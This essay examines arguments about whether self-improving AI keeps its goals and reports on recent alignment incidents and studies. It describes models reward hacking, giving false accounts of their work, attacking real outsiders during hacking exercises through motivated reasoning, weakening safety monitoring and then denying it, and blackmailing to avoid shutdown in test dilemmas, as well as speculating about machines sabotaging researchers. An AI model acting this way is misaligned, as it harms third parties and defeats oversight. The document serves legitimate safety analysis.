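The two machines could instead share a single scoring rule that credits them for the same paperclips. Salib replies that training may not have made the first machine care about the rule. If training rewarded it for bending wire into paperclips, it may have come to value bending metal. Its successor, trained with the same rule, might discover that casting paperclips is faster and come to value casting. The successor would be a disaster by the first machine's values, even though it is better by the rule's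 standard.

Researchers have seen trained systems pick up the wrong goal in this way. In one experiment that Salib cites, a program earned rewards for opening chests, each of which required a key. Keys were scarce during training, so it learned to collect them all. When researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key before opening the last chest. To pass its real goal on to a successor, such a program would first have to find that goal among its own parameters, and Salib notes that nobody yet knew how to do this.

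His second premise is that machines will see this danger before they can avoid it. He considers three abilities a machine could acquire: improving itself, seeing the risk of a successor with different goals, and instilling its own goals in that successor. The order in which the machine acquires them determines what it does.

| Order of abilities | What the machine does |
|---|---|
| Improve, see the risk, instil goals | Improves until it sees the risk, then waits until it can instil its goals |
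| Improve, instil goals, see the risk | Improves without stopping |
| See the risk, improve, instil goals | Waits until it can instil its goals |
| See the risk, instil goals, improve | Waits until it can do both |
| Instil goals, see the risk, improve | Improves as soon as it can |
| Instil goals, improve, see the risk | Improves as soon as it can |

Salib thinks the third order is by far the most likely, because it goes from the easiest ability to the hardest. People can understand the risk from watching *Terminator 2*, a small number can improve on the best AI, and nobody knows how to instil goals reliably. He therefore predicts that progress will level off at about human ability, at least if the decision is left to the machines. People would then have a fair chance of solving the problem first.

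The third premise is that machines could stick to this decision together, even though people seem unable to stop racing one another. There might be only a few such machines at first, and they might be able to read one another's code. Salib suggests they could also corrupt researchers' data or put bugs in their programs to stop people from building a superintelligence.

### The careless machine and the obedient one

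Salib's argument applies to machines that look ahead, but a machine that doesn't could overtake them. KvmanThinking (2025) raised a similar puzzle on LessWrong in *Shouldn't taking over the world be easier than recursively self-improving*. The commenter faul_sname replied that if 99 AIs out of 100 refuse to build a successor that might not share their goals, the hundredth will build it. That AI may not care what its successor pursues, or may wrongly think it has solved the problem.

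KvmanThinking replied that anything with goals cares whether they are achieved. But faul_sname had in mind today's AI agents, language models that use tools in a loop. If someone tells one to speed up a piece of code, it will rearrange the operations and test the result, but it is very unlikely to check whether the code will help to train a rival. The Darwin Gödel Machine also kept new versions without checking their goals.

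Salib excludes systems like these from his thesis. He says a system without even a basic model of its own goals isn't self-improving in his sense, though he considers it a serious danger if people use it to improve AI. This limit is reasonable, but it means his thesis doesn't cover the route engineers are already taking.

People may also order an AI to build a stronger one. Another commenter, Josh Snider, agreed that an AI might find it very hard to give a stronger one exactly its own values, but he expected its makers to have it do the work anyway. He said that earlier versions of Claude and ChatGPT had already helped create the current ones. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Jack Clark expects that AI systems could soon design, build and train more capable ones by themselves.

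An obedient machine doesn't need to know how to pass on its own goal, because it can write faster training code while people choose what the training rewards. Salib grants that people could waste the pause he predicts by pushing ahead themselves. He hopes that machines would sabotage them, but this isn't very reassuring, because a machine that secretly corrupts its makers' research to protect its own goal is already acting against them.

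### Copying a goal without understanding it

A machine that looks ahead has safer options than training a new mind. It could run on faster chips, use better tools or make a thousand copies of itself, all without altering the network that contains its goal. Salib answers that copies might compete, that large groups often pursue things none of their members want, and that even a large speedup could change a mind's priorities. People would also probably notice a machine building a chip factory.

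These risks are real, but they depend on the goal. Copies compete if each one's goal is to bend the most metal itself. Copies of System C don't have this conflict, because a marked file counts no matter which copy marks it.

The machine could also edit its own network in small steps and keep a backup. Salib warned in a reply to readers on the AI Alignment Forum that a version whose goal had changed would not want to restore the backup. The machine could let an unchanged copy of itself decide whether to restore it, but the copy would have to notice the change, and a new goal may not affect behaviour until much later.

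Still, copying a goal is easier than what the makers had to do. The machine's goal is already stored in a file, so the machine can duplicate it without knowing what it is, just as a photocopier can reproduce a letter in any language. The makers had no such record of their own wants, some of which don't exist yet.

This difference weakens one of Salib's reassurances. He argues that it would be good news if machines learned to instil goals before they could improve themselves, because instilling goals would then have to be easier than improving AI, which people can already do. But a machine might find it easy to preserve its own goal while people still found it hard to specify theirs. Self-improvement would be least risky for machines with simple goals, such as counting marked files. A machine with a goal as complicated as human values would have more to lose from a small error, and so more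 reason to delay improving itself.

### Whether the makers could use the method

Suppose a machine goes further and learns how to give a new mind any goal it chooses, which would be a great advance on anything its makers could do. The machine still couldn't learn from this method which goal its makers wanted. System C, for example, could use the method to build a brilliant successor devoted to marking files.

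If the makers obtained the machine's method for passing on its goal, they could use it to instil a goal of their own. But they would need the machine to share the method honestly. A machine with the wrong goal has a reason to keep the method secret, or to offer a version that produces successors loyal to itself, and its makers might not be able to tell that version from the real one.

The prospects are better if the machine already has roughly the right goal. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* argues that AI systems about as capable as people could do more research on this problem in a few months than the whole field has done so far. At first they would only need to build a slightly more capable successor that people could still trust, which is much like the task people face now. They might even use the same method, training the successor on difficult instructions and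 relying on it to apply what it learned elsewhere. That method has to work the first time, when people use it, or a machine with some other goal will be doing the research. If it works, the machine will have a reason to use its skill for its makers, though it will still have to find out what they want.

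## The argument from how software is developed

Kruel also argued that nobody would build a brilliant machine with a terrible goal by accident. He thought engineers careless enough to give a machine the wrong purpose would also be careless enough to spoil its intelligence, and that a company whose product kept misreading people would repair it or drop it. Unlike most of the arguments so far, this one is about what developers are likely to produce rather than what a machine would do once it existed, so it could be true even if such a machine is possible.

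### Kruel's ten steps

Kruel set out the argument in ten steps during his 2013 exchange with Bensinger, starting with the AI's ability. He argues that superhuman general intelligence, reached by a seed AI that improves itself, is a very small target that a slight error will miss. Intelligent behaviour also doesn't appear as an unintended consequence, because unintended consequences are mostly chaotic. Mathematica, a program for doing mathematics, won't prove the Riemann hypothesis if nobody has programmed it to. So people will get a machine that can outsmart them only if they intend to build one and manage to put that intention into code.

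The argument's next two steps are that intelligence is useful because it lets a system hit small targets in large, disorderly spaces, and that taking over the world would require the machine to hit a great many of them.

The last five steps move from ability to purpose. People will design almost all of the first AIs, so their purpose will come from people. As in the last premise of the argument from ability, it is easier to build a machine that uses its intelligence on everything than one that uses it selectively. A machine able to take over the world is therefore very unlikely to be confused about its purpose, unless its makers wanted it to be. Kruel concludes that nearly all dangerous AIs designed by people will be made dangerous on purpose by malicious people.

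He expected AI to cause catastrophes, and he thought people might bring about their own extinction with much less than superhuman intelligence. He rejected only the scenario in which well-meaning engineers build a superintelligence that gets its purpose wrong.

Kruel also argued that if taking over the world requires solving at least $N$ problems, a machine that takes over by mistake has succeeded $N$ times at carrying out a stupid plan. He asked whether people were more likely to build that machine or one that fails at its stupid plan because it does other stupid things too.

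Some arithmetic shows how strong this argument can be. Suppose a superintelligence needs 1,000 parts to work, its purpose is one more part, and the engineers have the same independent chance of getting each one right. If that chance is 90%, all 1,000 will practically never work together. A team whose machine does work was probably getting at least 99.9% of its parts right, so it would get the purpose wrong only about once in 1,000 projects. But this assumes that a purpose is a part like any other. Bensinger denied that, writing that a programmer who can hit one small target won't necessarily hit every other small target that matters.

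Kruel's claim about unintended consequences is also doubtful. He observed that when ordinary software fails, it usually crashes, freezes or halts, and that a failing self-driving car will usually stop. He asked why a general AI should be the one kind of software that fails by working superbly at the wrong thing. Another commenter mentioned a spreadsheet whose arithmetic goes wrong in the twentieth binary digit. It runs smoothly, but its answers are off by about one part in a million. Programmers tend to find crashes first, so the faults that survive in finished software are often ones that don't stop it from running.

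### The robot student

Kruel's best illustration uses Goertzel's proposed test of general intelligence, in which a robot enrols at a university, takes the same classes as the human students and earns a degree. Kruel agreed that such a robot might kill a student who was blocking its way to class. Its makers would see that as a failure, and it would mean that they hadn't foreseen what their code would do. But then they would also have failed to foresee behaviour that damages the robot. During the fight, for example, it might mistake its own arm for the student's and break it.

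Kruel used the example of a robot that attends university. Its makers have to teach it to use the stairs instead of jumping from the fourth floor, and he saw no reason why teaching it not to strangle its classmates should be any harder. If they could make a robot that does everything else a student does, they would then be able to teach it that as well.

Bensinger answered that a robot might injure somebody because it doesn't understand that it is doing so, or because it understands and doesn't care, and that only the first is a failure of intelligence. A robot that wants to become more intelligent has a reason to protect its own arm, because a badly damaged robot can't learn much, but it doesn't automatically have a reason to protect a person's arm.

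Kruel is nevertheless right about this robot. Its makers would hear about a strangled student at least as quickly as about a broken arm, and they would switch it off. The harder case is a robot that leaves people alone because violence would get it expelled. It earns the same degree as a robot that cares about its classmates, and its makers see the same good behaviour until it no longer needs the university.

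### At which generation would it stop?

Kruel also asked his opponents at what point in software's development things would go wrong. He argued that software is better than it used to be at understanding and doing what people mean, and that the next generation and the one after it will be better still. Yet his opponents expected the series to end with software that understands people superhumanly well but is catastrophically worse than all its predecessors at doing what they mean.

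He guessed that they would answer by assuming a sudden jump from narrow tools to a seed AI that very quickly makes itself superhumanly powerful. He wrote that he would fully agree with them about the danger if he accepted that assumption, but he rejected it because he thought such a seed was impossible.

Several people replied that no software had ever cared about its users, so there was no trend to extend. Siri, for example, matched the word "where" to a mapping service without knowing what a place was. Kruel answered that understanding comes in degrees, and that a program that correctly transcribes 98% of his speech understands it better, in his sense, than one that correctly transcribes 95%.

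A better reply is that Kruel's trend could continue without reversing and still end in disaster. One commenter pointed out that a very stupid adult is much more dangerous than a very clever child, because adults are allowed to drive cars. Bensinger similarly argued that people know far more about human values than can-openers do, but need that knowledge to be equally safe because they have far more power. If each generation of software misreads people half as often as the last, but each misreading does ten times the damage, the expected damage grows fivefold with every generation.

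### Four ways for a project to fail

To find out where he and Kruel really disagreed, Bensinger separated the flaws that could ruin a self-improving AI. An **intelligence defeater** stops the system from becoming capable, and a **Friendliness defeater** makes its goals bad for people. Either can show itself early, while the system is still weak, or late, when it is close to superintelligence. The AI that runs the hospital could have any of them:

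| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| **Intelligence defeater** | After its third rewrite of its own planner, the system can no longer schedule an operation | The system has always stored what it learns in one compact format, which turns out to have no room for the ideas it needs next, so it stops improving |
| **Friendliness defeater** | In its first week, the system turns away patients who are hard to cure | The system has learned that patients are well when they stop complaining. This works until it can design a drug that removes the wish to complain |

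Bensinger thought late defeaters would be much harder for people to understand, because by then the system would be changing too quickly to follow. He also allowed for another kind of late Friendliness defeater, in which the system starts with good values but loses them while rewriting itself, because it isn't yet clever enough to keep them stable.

One argument Bensinger attributed to Kruel was that early intelligence defeaters are so common that there is little point in worrying about anything else. Bensinger rejected this because one can say of nearly any new technology that "lots of complicated things" would have to go right. Kruel replied that the burden of proof was on the people announcing the danger. If a stranger told you about a risk that only he could deal with, you wouldn't give him money just because you couldn't refute him. This is a fair argument about donations, but it gives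 no reason to think that self-improvement will fail.

Bensinger accepted a second argument for many early defeaters, that programmers incompetent enough to produce an obviously unfriendly machine would probably produce one that doesn't work. He conceded a good deal, since the argument covers the robot that strangles its classmates and probably the hospital system that turns patients away in its first week.

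They disagreed mainly about late defeaters. A machine that pursues almost any goal has a strong reason to look ahead for flaws that would stop it from getting cleverer. The hospital's system would replace its storage format before the format became a problem, since it would cure fewer patients and mark fewer files if it stopped improving. It has no such reason to look for flaws in its Friendliness, because a better definition of "well" isn't an improvement by the definition it already uses. So as the machine gets cleverer, it takes over the work of finding intelligence defeaters from its makers, but not the work of finding late Friendliness defeaters.

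A commenter objected that a machine that was already Friendly would guard against late defeaters, since it would want to stay Friendly. Bensinger agreed, and added that once a machine is Friendly, it will stay Friendly. That is too strong, because his own description of late defeaters includes good values that drift before the machine can protect them. But his main point still holds, which is that a machine with nearly the right values will protect them, including the faulty part.

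Bensinger also claimed that intelligence "predicts non-Friendliness", since most machines that avoid every intelligence defeater would still have goals that are bad for people. This argument is less convincing because it seems to rely on counting possible machines, and Kruel had insisted that developers won't pick an AI at random from the space of possible minds. Bensinger replied that nobody had said they would, but argued that knowing the result isn't random doesn't help people much if the development process is too complicated for them to predict. How well people can predict and correct the result depends on what feedback they get.

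### What reality corrects

In a later exchange, Bensinger said that reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs but not when it has the wrong preferences. An engineer who is wrong about the strength of steel will see the bridge fall, whatever the bridge was for. Someone who reasons badly enough to get biochemistry wrong will probably get economics wrong too, so there are many opportunities to discover the fault. But caring less about people doesn't make anyone worse at predicting a planet's orbit.

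This is a reason to treat a purpose differently from the other parts of a machine. Suppose again that the engineers get each of 1,000 parts right 90% of the time at the first attempt. Tests then expose 99 of every 100 mistakes, and the engineers fix them. Each part now works 99.9% of the time, and all 1,000 work in about 37% of projects. But if no test exposes a mistake in the purpose, the purpose is still wrong in one project in ten, even though the engineers took equal care over everything. Success with the 1,000 parts is therefore much weaker evidence about the purpose than Kruel's counting argument suggested.

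Bensinger gave three more specific reasons, using an AI that is supposed to fill the universe with diamond:

1. The AI might really want to calculate digits of pi, and make diamonds because it has worked out that this is what its programmers reward. It would do just as well in training as an AI that wanted diamonds.

2. Changes that make an AI better at one Atari game tend to make it better at others, but they don't tend to make it care more about diamonds.

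3. An AI with half of the abilities it needs has a reason to acquire the rest. An AI that has picked up half of the goal, and likes carbon atoms in general, has no reason to acquire the other half.

He had made a similar argument in 2013. He said that self-improvement can start clumsily and build on itself, because a machine slightly better than people at making AI more efficient can make an even better one. But a machine that is half good and edits its own morality is at least as likely to end up 40% good as 60% good.

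The forum user 1a3orn replied that this was true only if developers let it be. Training corrects an AI for whatever the developers choose to penalise. If half of the training examples reward treating people well, training will penalise the AI for bad behaviour as well as for false beliefs. 1a3orn also disputed the claim about half a goal, arguing that feedback becomes more detailed as an AI learns. Once an AI has learned never to lie, training will next correct it for refusing to lie to Nazis, much as a simulated robot first learns to stumble forward and then to walk.

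1a3orn is right that people can supply a signal where nature doesn't, and developers of language models now do this on a huge scale. But that signal can reflect only what graders notice and how they judge it, whereas a faulty bridge falls whether or not anybody is watching. The AI that secretly prefers pi gets full marks from every grader, and more examples of the same kind won't distinguish it from the AI its makers wanted.

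Abilities that only people can judge have the same weakness, so Bensinger's asymmetry is strongest for skills that a machine can check by itself.

### A model that failed its tests

Kruel expected people to provide the missing correction. He wrote that a new generation of AI would not survive research and the market unless it was better than its rivals at understanding and doing what people mean. Researchers would fix or abandon any AI that tended towards unlimited action long before it was clever enough to deceive them.

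OpenAI did something very similar on 28 September 2026, when it cancelled the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), a Wall Street Journal report, describes the model as better than the company's earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. OpenAI had planned to put it into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. But the model did badly on tests of alignment, which measure how closely its behaviour matches what people want. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had done, and it went ahead without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

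According to Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had improved on "laziness" but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and telling users about its work. So a company in a highly competitive market shelved a more capable product because it didn't do what people meant, and said it would work on the safety of later models instead. This is good evidence for Kruel's argument, although Zeff calls it a rare case.

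The episode does not fit his trend neatly, however. The model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had been an improvement in this respect. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that Astra set off about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes another test, which gave models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the security systems around them. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

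GPT-6.1 Astra was better than its predecessor at completing tasks but worse at keeping to what people had asked for. Kruel had asked at which generation that could happen. The setback was small compared with the one he was asking about, and the developers noticed it, but it shows that the two abilities need not improve together from one version to the next.

Checks before release may also come too late. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating test responded to an earlier incident in which agents taking one of OpenAI's hacking evaluations broke into another company's systems. OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks and held back certain larger runs for longer, until it had set stricter standards for them. It restarted a large run on 28 August. According to its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI now also requires a model to pass an alignment evaluation before its own staff can use it. Developers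 did fix the fault, as Kruel predicted, but only after it had harmed somebody outside the company. A machine that helps to design its successor does its most important work before any customer sees it, so the market can't correct it at that stage.

### What approval selects for

Customers can also reward the wrong thing. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them far too readily. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that users sometimes prefer more agreeable answers. Together with other changes, the new reward had weakened the main reward that kept flattery in check.

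The update scored well on the usual tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update because the users had responded well.

Bensinger had predicted this kind of failure. He agreed with Kruel that the market would favour AIs that seemed better at doing what people mean, but he expected them to satisfy people's short-term desires rather than their long-term ones. Another commenter in 2013 suggested that software which understands its users might grow out of advertising, the one industry that profits directly from modelling what people want, in the sense of what they "will click on and hopefully buy".

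The quick withdrawal of GPT-4o's update also supports Kruel's argument, because the flattery was obvious once millions of people had used it. Developers can remove a fault that people notice and dislike, even if they released it because people liked it at first. But a late Friendliness defeater is by definition a fault that doesn't show while the machine is weak. Suppose that of 100 candidate designs, 40 are sound, 50 have a visible fault and 10 have a hidden one. If testing removes 45 of the visibly faulty designs, 55 remain. The proportion of sound designs rises from 40% to 73%, which makes the testing well worth doing, but the proportion with a hidden fault also rises, from 10% to 18%.

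Kruel thought this category would be empty in the early stages, since an unfriendly seed wouldn't be clever enough to hide what it was. A commenter replied that pretending to be friendly doesn't even take human-level intelligence, and that a machine could do it by accident. The commenter added that people who behave well with little power don't always behave well with a lot, and gave elected politicians as an example. GPT-6.1 Astra, though far from a superintelligence, gave misleading accounts of its own work, which supports the reply. Its developers caught it, which supports Kruel, but they could count only the deceptions they detected.

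### How developers build such systems now

Neither man was describing how companies now build AI. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a vast amount of human writing. They then train it to act as an assistant, using ratings that people or other models give its answers. After that, they train it on tasks that a computer can check, such as writing a program that must pass certain tests or solving a mathematics problem with a known answer. Developers work on the model's behaviour throughout this process. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra's improvement to changes that ranged from the first stage of training to more careful and consistent grading during reinforcement learning.

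The finished model can then help make the next one. It writes code, runs experiments and proposes new ones, while people choose the aims and review the results. The self-improving system is then the whole company, including its people, rather than one program rewriting its own code.

### What this does to the 2013 arguments

Bensinger's warning was urgent partly because he thought people might learn to build a decent artificial programmer before an excellent artificial ethicist. Language models learned a good deal about ethics before they could program decently, so a self-improving system built from one starts with a fair idea of what people ordinarily mean.

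He had also argued that a machine's understanding comes too late to help anyone write its seed. This is true of a single machine that grows from one piece of code, but companies train a series of models, and each can help with the next. A later commenter under Bensinger's essay mentioned constitutional AI, Anthropic's method in which a model criticises and rewrites its answers according to a written list of principles and is then trained on the results. Developers thus use a model's understanding of ethics to change how it behaves, though this may change only what it writes, not what it cares about.

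Current AI development weakens Kruel's argument at least as much. He assumed that people would have to intend and successfully encode each ability, and inferred that if they managed this, they would also manage to encode the AI's purpose. Developers now train a model broadly and then test it to find out what it can do. OpenAI at first thought that GPT-6 Astra might have reached a critical level of hacking ability, and concluded that it had only after running more evaluations. During one of them, the model found and used two previously unknown security flaws. If developers can produce an ability without planning it in detail, its presence is weak evidence that they have conveyed anything else precisely.

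Training also continues after a model has learned to understand people from human writing. The later stages reward the model for finishing tasks, which can strengthen a habit of going ahead without permission. This may be why GPT-6.1 Astra became both less lazy and more presumptuous, though there could be other causes.

Kruel was closer to right about the pace. He expected no sudden jump from well-behaved tools to an all-powerful machine, and he predicted that people would be part of any transition. So far they have been, which gives them many chances to fix or drop a bad model. But the correction he relied on comes from people examining each generation. If models also take over testing and grading their successors, a fault they share with those successors could pass every check.

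## What current AI models know when they do what was not wanted

When GPT-6.1 Astra went ahead without asking permission, it may not have realised that users wanted it to ask, or it may have realised and gone ahead anyway. The behaviour looks the same in both cases. Clearer instructions might help in the first case, but explaining users' wishes to a model that already understands them would achieve little. Researchers can investigate which case applies by questioning today's models, stopping them halfway through a task and running them again with something changed.

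### Asking, telling and replaying

Suppose the hospital's system has turned away a patient who would be hard to cure, and the directors want to know whether it understood that they would object. They can describe the case to it in a separate conversation and ask whether they would object. They can tell it plainly to treat such patients and see whether it obeys. Or they can replay the case from just before the decision with one fact changed, for example by adding a note that no other hospital will take the patient.

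| Test | Suggests ignorance | Suggests indifference | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask separately | It says the directors would approve | It says they would object | The answer may not be what guided the act |
| State the wish plainly | It stops | It carries on | It may obey an order without caring about the reason for it |
| Replay with one fact altered | It acts differently once it has the fact | It acts the same | It may overlook the fact, or notice that the replay is artificial |

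Asking the model is the easiest of these tests and the weakest. A correct answer shows that the model can reach the right judgement when asked, but the question may never have come up while it was working. Answers also depend on wording. Anthropic found that models often responded differently to "What's going on?" than to a direct question about whether they were connected to the real internet. Researchers can also read a model's chain of thought, the notes it writes as it works, but these don't include everything that influences the model.

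Replaying comes closest to testing whether a model cares about harm. If telling a model that somebody will get hurt never changes what it does, then the harm probably doesn't affect its decisions, whatever it writes about the harm. The test is imperfect because researchers usually have to simulate the rest of the world, and because the model may have started misbehaving before the point where the replay begins.

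### Cheating that the model would not defend

Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture. Older examples seem to come from ignorance. The game-playing programs that moved in circles for points did not know what their designers wanted them to do.

METR, which tests AI models, reported in June 2025 that much more knowledgeable models did the same kind of thing. In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to make a piece of code faster. It found the correct answer that the scoring software had already calculated, submitted that, and interfered with how the code was timed. When METR later asked a model whether such behaviour matched the user's intentions, the model answered no.

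Because METR asked afterwards, the model might have made this judgement only when prompted. But o3 often cheated even when instructed not to, which is stronger evidence of what it knew because it had the information before it acted. A model could still be unsure whether some actions count as cheating, but copying the examiner's answer clearly does.

An attempt to hide something is another clue that a model knows its behavior is unwanted, since it would otherwise have little reason to hide it. Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* describes a later METR study in which an internal OpenAI model ignored an instruction to use particular software, then added code to erase the evidence of how it had reached its answer. Cheating is also not confined to a few odd tasks. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, reported finding it in all of its tests of hacking ability.

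### A replayed incident

In the same month, UK AISI discovered worse behaviour in an exercise it had given Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people or organisations. In the most serious case, it tried to get malicious code into a software project run by someone with no connection to the exercise, and created fake accounts to pressure that person. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says this caused no real-world harm.

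The model had called its target a "persona", so it might have mistaken a real person for a character in the exercise. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that in August the institute's researchers weren't yet sure when the model had understood that it was acting in the real world.

To find out, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the case in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). On long tasks, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and removed wording that described real people as simulated. They then added between zero and 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the target was a real person unconnected with the exercise and that the internet was real. They ran the model 25 times at each of nine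 levels of clarification, with a simulator in place of the internet. Separately, they gave it the same summaries and asked whether continuing would harm anyone.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would be harmful and outside the exercise. But even with all 16 clarifications, it continued to attack, or to prepare an attack, in all 25 runs.

When the researchers also added a section telling Mythos 5 not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs. The true rate could be between about 3% and 31%, but the drop is far too large to be chance. The model could already say that a real person would be harmed, so the new section mainly added an order, which it usually obeyed even though the harm alone had not stopped it. If the researchers had only tested the effect of stating their wish plainly, the model would have seemed merely ignorant.

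Six of the seven models in the main comparison, all except Claude Opus 5.5, often continued in situations where they said, when asked, that a real person would be harmed. But when the researchers asked only whether the target was real, the mismatch between what the models said and what they did was clear in only three, Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5. The other models may have answered the question about harm cautiously, without having decided whether a real person was involved.

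### An honest mistake or a convenient one

Mythos 5 often wrote, while working, that the target was simulated. If it believed this, then when it acted it did not know the most important fact, which was that the target was real, even if it gave the right answer elsewhere.

Järviniemi and colleagues doubt that it was an ordinary mistake. They listed 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave when asked whether the target was real. The most common was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, so the person running it must be an AI, though many human programmers keep such a file. Mythos 5 sometimes treated dates in 2026 as evidence of a simulation, though it was released in June 2026. Someone who is just bad at weighing evidence should make mistakes in both directions, but all these arguments favoured the conclusion that let the model continue. Mythos 5 also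 made more of them than less capable models from the same company, so lack of ability doesn't explain them. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to finish the task.

Anthropic reached a similar view of a separate incident, which it analysed in September 2026. Mythos 5 had been told that it had no internet access, but a mistake in setting up the exercise had given it access. The model published malicious code in a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. In July, Anthropic had thought the model attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. The company later decided that it had relied too much on what the model said it believed.

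Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence at all by showing separate copies of the model each result from the incident by itself. They judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. The model could therefore draw the right conclusion, but the copy that did the work rarely did so, clearly identifying evidence as real after only about 1% of its actions.

Anthropic also replayed the moment when the model was about to commit to its plan. Stronger signs that the internet was real raised the share of runs in which the model said it was real from about 11% to 88%, but the model took the unsanctioned action in about 45% of runs either way. When the researchers inserted one line stating that the target was a live machine on the public internet, the model abandoned its original route every time. In 22% of runs, it then looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

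This looks more favourable than the UK AISI result, where plain statements that the person was real made no difference. The difference may be partly due to where the information appeared. Mythos 5 stopped at once 90% of the time when a reminder of which systems were part of the exercise was the last thing it read, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. A clarification in a long summary is soon followed by many turns of the model's own work.

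Mythos 5 admitted that it might be doing real harm in response to 13% of ordinary follow-up questions, and 27% when told that its operators would not read the answer. When it admitted this and the researchers asked why it was carrying on, it usually withdrew the admission, and it stopped or scaled back what it was doing in only 7% of cases. In one exchange, it had put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then called that figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 2% or less.

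Mythos 5 could work out that the target was real, and an unmistakable statement of that fact could stop it. But it seems to have lost sight of the fact when the fact was inconvenient, so neither "ignorant" nor "indifferent" describes the model very well. Kruel had argued that nobody would build a selectively ignorant machine by accident, but Anthropic seems to have unintentionally built one that partly fits that description.

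The cause of this biased reasoning is still unclear. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may reward a model for reaching whatever conclusion lets it complete its task. Anthropic found examples of biased reasoning in its training records, but the examples did not become more frequent as training continued, and Anthropic found no single cause.

### Cases that look more like misreading

In another of the incidents that Anthropic analysed, Claude Opus 4.7 instead misunderstood what its instructions covered. It was supposed to attack a fictional company and attacked a real one with the same name. Its reasoning correctly described the company as real, but it assumed that the company was part of the exercise because the name matched and it could reach the company's systems from the exercise network. When researchers replayed the case with clues that nobody had authorised the attack,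 Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Anthropic still considers the model reckless, since it almost never questioned its assumption before acting on it.

In a third incident, an internal research model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was looking at a complete copy. It stopped when it discovered its mistake, as a well-meaning but misinformed model might. In most of Anthropic's replays, however, the same model kept attacking, so a single run can make a model look better or worse than it usually is.

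In October 2026 OpenAI described two cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's own safety monitoring. People also misread instructions this way, and OpenAI thought the agents might have been too persistent in a harmless way. But one of them then falsely denied what it had done. It may have known the company would object, or the denial may have been just another inaccurate report of its own work. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation. Replaying the cases with instructions that expressly exclude the monitoring would help, because an agent that had only misread its instructions should then leave the monitoring alone.

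### Why a model holds back

Good behaviour needs the same scrutiny. Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated hacking exercises to see how often eight models would attack outsiders. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, Opus 5 in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did.

The chains of thought suggest that these low scores have different causes. When Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 held back, they mostly reasoned that the attack was harmful or outside the exercise. GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned about practical obstacles, as did Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 when they held back. GPT-5.5's perfect record is not very reassuring, because a more capable model with the same priorities might get past those obstacles.

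The newer Anthropic models' results are also in doubt because these models were much more likely to suspect that their conduct was being tested. Mythos 5 considered this in only 2% of runs. Its successors may have better values or be better at recognising a test, and the researchers can't tell how much each contributed to their results. GPT-6 Astra's result is similarly hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs it correctly said that the results it was getting were fabricated.

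The rates also depend heavily on the test. In Anthropic's own simulation of its incident, Mythos 5 took seriously harmful actions about 80% of the time. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so roughly 30% of the time, and only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

### Teaching the reasons

If a model knows that something is wrong and does it anyway, developers need to train it to act on what it knows. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of doing this at Anthropic. They tested models on fictional dilemmas in which an AI has a goal and finds an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmailing an engineer who is about to shut it down. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in 22% of cases, averaged over three such tests.

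Training the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar dilemmas reduced the rate only to 15%. When the AI in the examples also discussed the ethics of its choice, the rate fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as much of this material, it fell to about 1%.

In the most efficient training, the user faced the dilemma instead of the AI, and the AI gave thoughtful advice. About 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of test-like examples. The model also did better on a separate, broader check for misbehaviour. Training on the test-like examples had not improved results on such checks, so it mostly raised test scores without fixing the underlying problem.

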